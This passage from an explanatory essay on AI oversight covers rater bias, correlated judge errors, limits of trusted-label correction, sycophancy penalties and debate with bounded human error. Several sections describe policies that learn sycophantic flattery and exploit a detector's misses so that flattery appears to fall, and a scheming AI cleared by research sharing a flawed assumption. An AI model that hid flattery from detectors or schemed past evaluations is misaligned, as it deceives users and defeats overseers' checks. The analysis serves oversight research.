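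Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar result for behaviour in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, a man who eats cake every day may love cake and plan well, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants.

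A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, absurd as it sounds. If the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest program that describes it, then "hates cake and plans perversely" is about as simple as "loves cake and plans sensibly", because reversing two signs turns one into the other. One of the simplest explanations is that the man makes no mistakes and wants to do everything he does. For ratings, this would mean that b is zero and confident advice really is better. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

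The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion through what he calls the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to work out roughly what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what they would do in every situation. He considers it wide open. A perfectly accurate model of the person would only imitate them. To do better than the person, an AI system needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate prediction does not provide that information.

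Correction is still possible despite these arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers must add "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. One such assumption is that tone alone does not make advice better, which would settle the example of the two recommendations. The remedies researchers have proposed all rely on something outside the ratings, either an assumption about how errors behave or labels from a more trusted source.

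### What disagreement can reveal

When raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement contains some information about errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used disagreement in patient records to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes, without knowing any patient's true condition. Their model gives each observer a table of probabilities, such as the chance of recording "yes" when the truth is "no". The calculation can start with the majority vote as a guess at the truth. It then estimates each observer's table from that guess, uses the tables to revise the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

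A simple case with three observers needs no computer. Three advisers judge whether each of many recommendations is sound. They make independent errors, and each is right equally often about sound and unsound recommendations. If advisers i and j are right with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and agree with probability Aᵢⱼ, then

2Aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Suppose the first adviser agrees with the second on 74% of recommendations and with the third on 66%, while the second and third agree on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so the first adviser is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. The equations also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, so we have to assume the advisers are right more often than wrong.

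The method fails if the advisers share errors. Suppose they judge only whether a recommendation sounds confident, which they do correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and that confidence matches soundness in 60% of cases. They will agree exactly as often as before, so the calculation will again give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Those figures measure how well the advisers detect confidence, and their accuracies at judging soundness are only 58%, 56% and 54%.

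Medical statisticians know this problem well, because they often have to assess diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them with. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tests often make related errors because they measure the same substance, or because they all work less well at some stages of a disease. Ignoring this biases estimates of the tests' accuracy.

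Adding the dependence to the model can leave too little information for a unique answer, as *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) explains. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results, which give seven independent proportions. Even without dependence, the model has seven unknowns, namely how common the disease is and two error rates for each test. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) studies one response, which is to assume in advance that most dependence terms are close to zero. That assumption would be wrong for raters who all like confident wording.

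Across Kohli's four tasks, the Dawid–Skene method and voting weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote of nine AI judges and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights were calculated from the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items in the main task. In about half of their wrong answers on these items, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none. Kohli could see this pattern only because 100 people had labelled each item.

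### Repeated ratings and different raters

If a client rates the same advice twice, the true value and the bias cancel in the difference between the two ratings, which has a variance of 2σ². Repeated ratings therefore measure how much a client's judgment varies from one occasion to the next, but they cannot detect a bias. They will also understate the variation if the client remembers the first rating.

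When two groups of raters, A and B, rate the same answers, the true value cancels and the average difference between their ratings is the difference between their biases, b_A(x) − b_B(x). If both groups are trying to measure the same thing, a nonzero difference shows that at least one is biased, but not which one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards are more sycophantic when users rate answers to their own questions, and a developer could test this by asking other people to rate the same answers. Randomly varying raters' workloads and breaks would show whether strain changes their preferences. These comparisons can't detect a bias that is the same in every group and condition.

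A developer can also vary the answer, for example by giving randomly chosen clients the same recommendation in plain or confident wording. If wording doesn't affect quality, any average difference between the two groups' immediate ratings would be a bias. Delayed ratings are harder to interpret, because confident wording may persuade more clients to follow good advice, and those clients would actually benefit.

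Using a variety of AI judges helps if they differ enough. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models provided about as much information as 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a safety dataset. However, three of the leading models alone reached 93.3% on RewardBench, so adding less accurate judges can lower accuracy despite their independence. A second copy of a judge, trained with a different random seed, added only 0.11 of an independent judge.

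The average correlation between judges can also mislead. If a few judges develop a weakness that the rest lack, the average correlation can fall even as majority votes become less reliable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes using a small set of trusted examples to identify which judges fail together and to choose a voting rule. In tests on eight collections of factual claims, with 100 trusted labels for each, the procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. Its main use so far is to stop developers from choosing a harmful specialised rule.

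### How far a few trusted labels can go

Trusted labels can measure a shared bias directly. Suppose 10,000 clients say whether some advice helped them, and 66% say yes. An expert follows another 200 clients closely and finds that 67% of them say yes but only 61% really benefited. The survey is therefore about 6 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is 60%. In general,

corrected average = average cheap rating + average of (trusted label − cheap rating) in the small set

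This removes the bias on average, but the correction itself is uncertain because it comes from only 200 people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much the cheap ratings can help. Let both kinds of label be yes or no, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Any unbiased method that uses only these labels is at best as precise as having

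1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many trusted labels and no cheap ones, even if the number of cheap ratings is unlimited.

Their main result applies when raters are no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. Let h be the share of the model's answers that are truly good, and a the share on which the cheap and trusted labels agree. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ h, then ρ² is at most one half, so the cheap ratings can at most double the effective number of trusted labels.

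The polite clients from the section on fitting models show how this works. They say yes to 30% of advice that did not help and no to 10% of advice that did. The table assumes an unlimited number of their ratings.

| Clients who really benefited | Survey agrees with the expert | 200 expert labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 325 |
| 75% | 85% | 313 |
| 90% | 88% | 264 |
| 95% | 89% | 236 |

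The condition for the factor-of-two limit holds only in the last two rows, but the gain is below two in every row. As the advice improves, the survey answers match the expert's judgment more often but become less useful. When 95% of clients benefit, most of the "no" answers come from clients the advice helped.

Without trusted labels, weak judges can reverse a ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that scores better models on yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, any additional question a model gets right is one the judge gets wrong. The judge marks that answer as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score. A policy that has become more accurate than its raters could be penalised in the same way for improving further.

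In experiments with AI judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, the possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped somewhat, but the gain remained below two when the judge was weaker than the evaluated model. Larger gains are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. That may be true of some delayed judgments, since a client can easily report whether a new job lasted a year. Checking is less likely to be that much easier when the question is whether another career would have been better.

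The theorem applies to estimating one policy's average score, but a reward model used in training must score each kind of answer accurately. The bias in ratings of confident investment advice is a poor guide to the bias in ratings of cautious medical advice. As with the noise-corrected losses described earlier, any bias in the trusted labels remains in the corrected ratings.

### Penalising a known bias

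When a developer knows which feature raters overvalue, subtracting a penalty from the reward may be enough. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement with a user's false belief more common:

penalty = max{0, (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)}

β is again the strength of optimisation, M₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the original policy's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. The developer subtracts the penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the original, so the rest of its behaviour changes as little as possible.

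In the earlier example, flattering answers made up 30% of the total and always earned 0.5 points more than honest ones. The penalty is then 0.5 points at any β. At β = 6, it keeps the share of flattering answers from rising to 90%, but it does not reduce the share below the original 30%. In the other example, 1% of flattering answers earned 2 points and the rest earned nothing. The formula then gives no penalty at β = 2 but a penalty of 0.73 points at β = 6, so a developer who strengthens optimisation has to recalculate the penalty.

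The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement during training, such as an AI judge or a classifier applied to the policy's internal activity. It also requires knowing that the user's belief is false. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, since agreement can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact.

For instance, if 30% of answers are flattering and a detector catches four fifths of them, subtle flattery in 6% of all answers escapes. With a penalty of 0.5 on the flattery it catches, training at β = 6 raises subtle flattery from 6% to 56% of all answers. Total flattery rises from 30% to 67%, compared with 90% without the penalty. Measured by the detector alone, flattery would appear to fall from 24% to 11%.

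Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward before choosing the best of several answers.

### Tolerating errors in unknown places

For biases that nobody has identified, Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests that developers design a procedure that gives safe results as long as people are not wrong too often, wherever their errors occur. The proposal builds on AI debate, in which two AI systems argue about a difficult question and break it into smaller ones that a person can answer.

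The assumption is that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, measured over some distribution of questions μ. In the debate, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters are ideally capable, Alice can win only if her argument still holds under every such replacement.

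Suppose Alice argues that an investment suits a client, and her case depends on a single human judgment that the client could bear a 20% loss. Bob can overrule that judgment and win, so Alice needs an argument that still holds without it, perhaps one that also draws on the client's savings, income and past decisions.

To stop Bob from overruling too much, Irving would freeze a copy of him, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. Cliff decides whether to reject each question, and the developer samples questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many. Cliff would need to have thought through much of the debate in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

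Choosing which questions μ should contain is a more basic difficulty. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%, in which case a low error rate on ordinary questions would offer no protection. Developers can instead record the questions that debaters actually ask and measure ε on those, but they would still have to assume that people rarely err on them.

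Wei Dai, who has long written about AI alignment, raised two objections in the comments. First, experiments cannot verify ε for many important questions, because nobody has correct answers to compare with the human ones. His second objection used an analogy with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs eventually stop. The questions relevant to any one program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer without exceeding his limit. Alice could then win only if she could prove her claim without the source.

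Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by giving larger teams of experts more time, and so roughly estimate ε if they know μ. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the procedure stops producing useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing". It sets ε by what is useful, so it gives no assurance that people err that rarely. The first option can reveal errors that more effort removes, but experts and ordinary raters may share other errors. He did not address the analogy, and the analogy seems to pose a serious problem for debates that rest on a few specialised judgments.

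Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued for a more detailed theory of human error. Some influences on raters produce mostly random mistakes, while manipulation produces predictable mistakes in a chosen direction. A single number such as ε does not distinguish the two kinds, although Irving's rule cautiously treats all errors as if an opponent had chosen them.

### Evaluators who have already seen the answer

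Help from AI systems might make people better evaluators, but it can also give them all the same wrong idea. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a last estimate. Half of them also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

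The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 got 75% right, so people who always accepted its answer would have done at least as well as people who researched each question. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

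Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. The research was somewhat informative, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Some increase may have been reasonable, because a model that is usually right deserves some trust. But participants who saw the same wrong answer tended to move in the same direction, so averaging more of their judgments would have made the mistake look better supported.

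In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people also failed to beat the model. The 192 participants discussed difficult questions freely with GPT-3.5, and a randomly chosen half also saw the model's arguments for both answers. The model alone got 75% right. Participants who did not see the arguments got 69%, and those who did got 73%, which was not statistically different from the model's score.

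The results come from non-experts, short periods of research and models that are now old. Everyone in the main study saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the study cannot show how well they would have done without it. Recchia and colleagues also did not test full debates. Still, the results are a reason for caution about giving more weight to confident raters, which is raised as a possible way to improve training in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). This would probably help if confidence came mainly from knowledge, but it would enlarge errors that evaluators had become more sure of by searching for evidence to support them.

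Reading an AI-written summary of their year could bias clients' delayed ratings, so it may be better to ask them about the year before showing them the summary. Simulated hindsight could be biased in a similar way if the evaluator has already read the advice.

### Many studies with one shared mistake

Shared errors are especially serious when one decision depends on many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe to deploy. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that the new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

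As an invented example, suppose a system is initially as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper always clears a system that isn't scheming, and clears a scheming system half the time. If the papers' errors are independent, ten favourable papers reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the theory they share is wrong, in which case all ten clear the system whether or not it is scheming. The probability is then about 9%, and a thousand more favourable papers based on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

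*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured a milder version of this mistake. It used ten AI judges on samples of 100 pairs to test whether the better answers in a dataset had a significant lead over the worse ones. In up to 28% of samples, the lead was significant when every vote counted as independent evidence, but not when each pair counted once.

Human researchers share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect hidden errors to be worse in AI research. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice, and some of these mistakes will not resemble human ones. Agents with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, and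 they can produce more work than people can review carefully.

Science normally corrects shared errors through delayed judgment, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may come too late for AI safety, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their paper does not measure how often such errors occur. Evidence that leading AI judges make many of the same mistakes supports their claim about shared errors, but it comes from judging short answers, which is very different from doing research.

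They see two ways to train agents for such work, and both have gaps. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope the skill carries over, but confirming that it did would require judging the harder work. Developers could instead divide a hard judgment into easier ones, as in debate, but some of the smaller judgments would still be difficult, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that share assumptions.

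Bowkis and colleagues propose practising on questions that someone can already answer. Non-experts could evaluate work that experts can check, or agents could attempt research projects that people completed after the agents' training cutoff. Reviewers could then learn which errors they all miss, at least on problems people have already solved.
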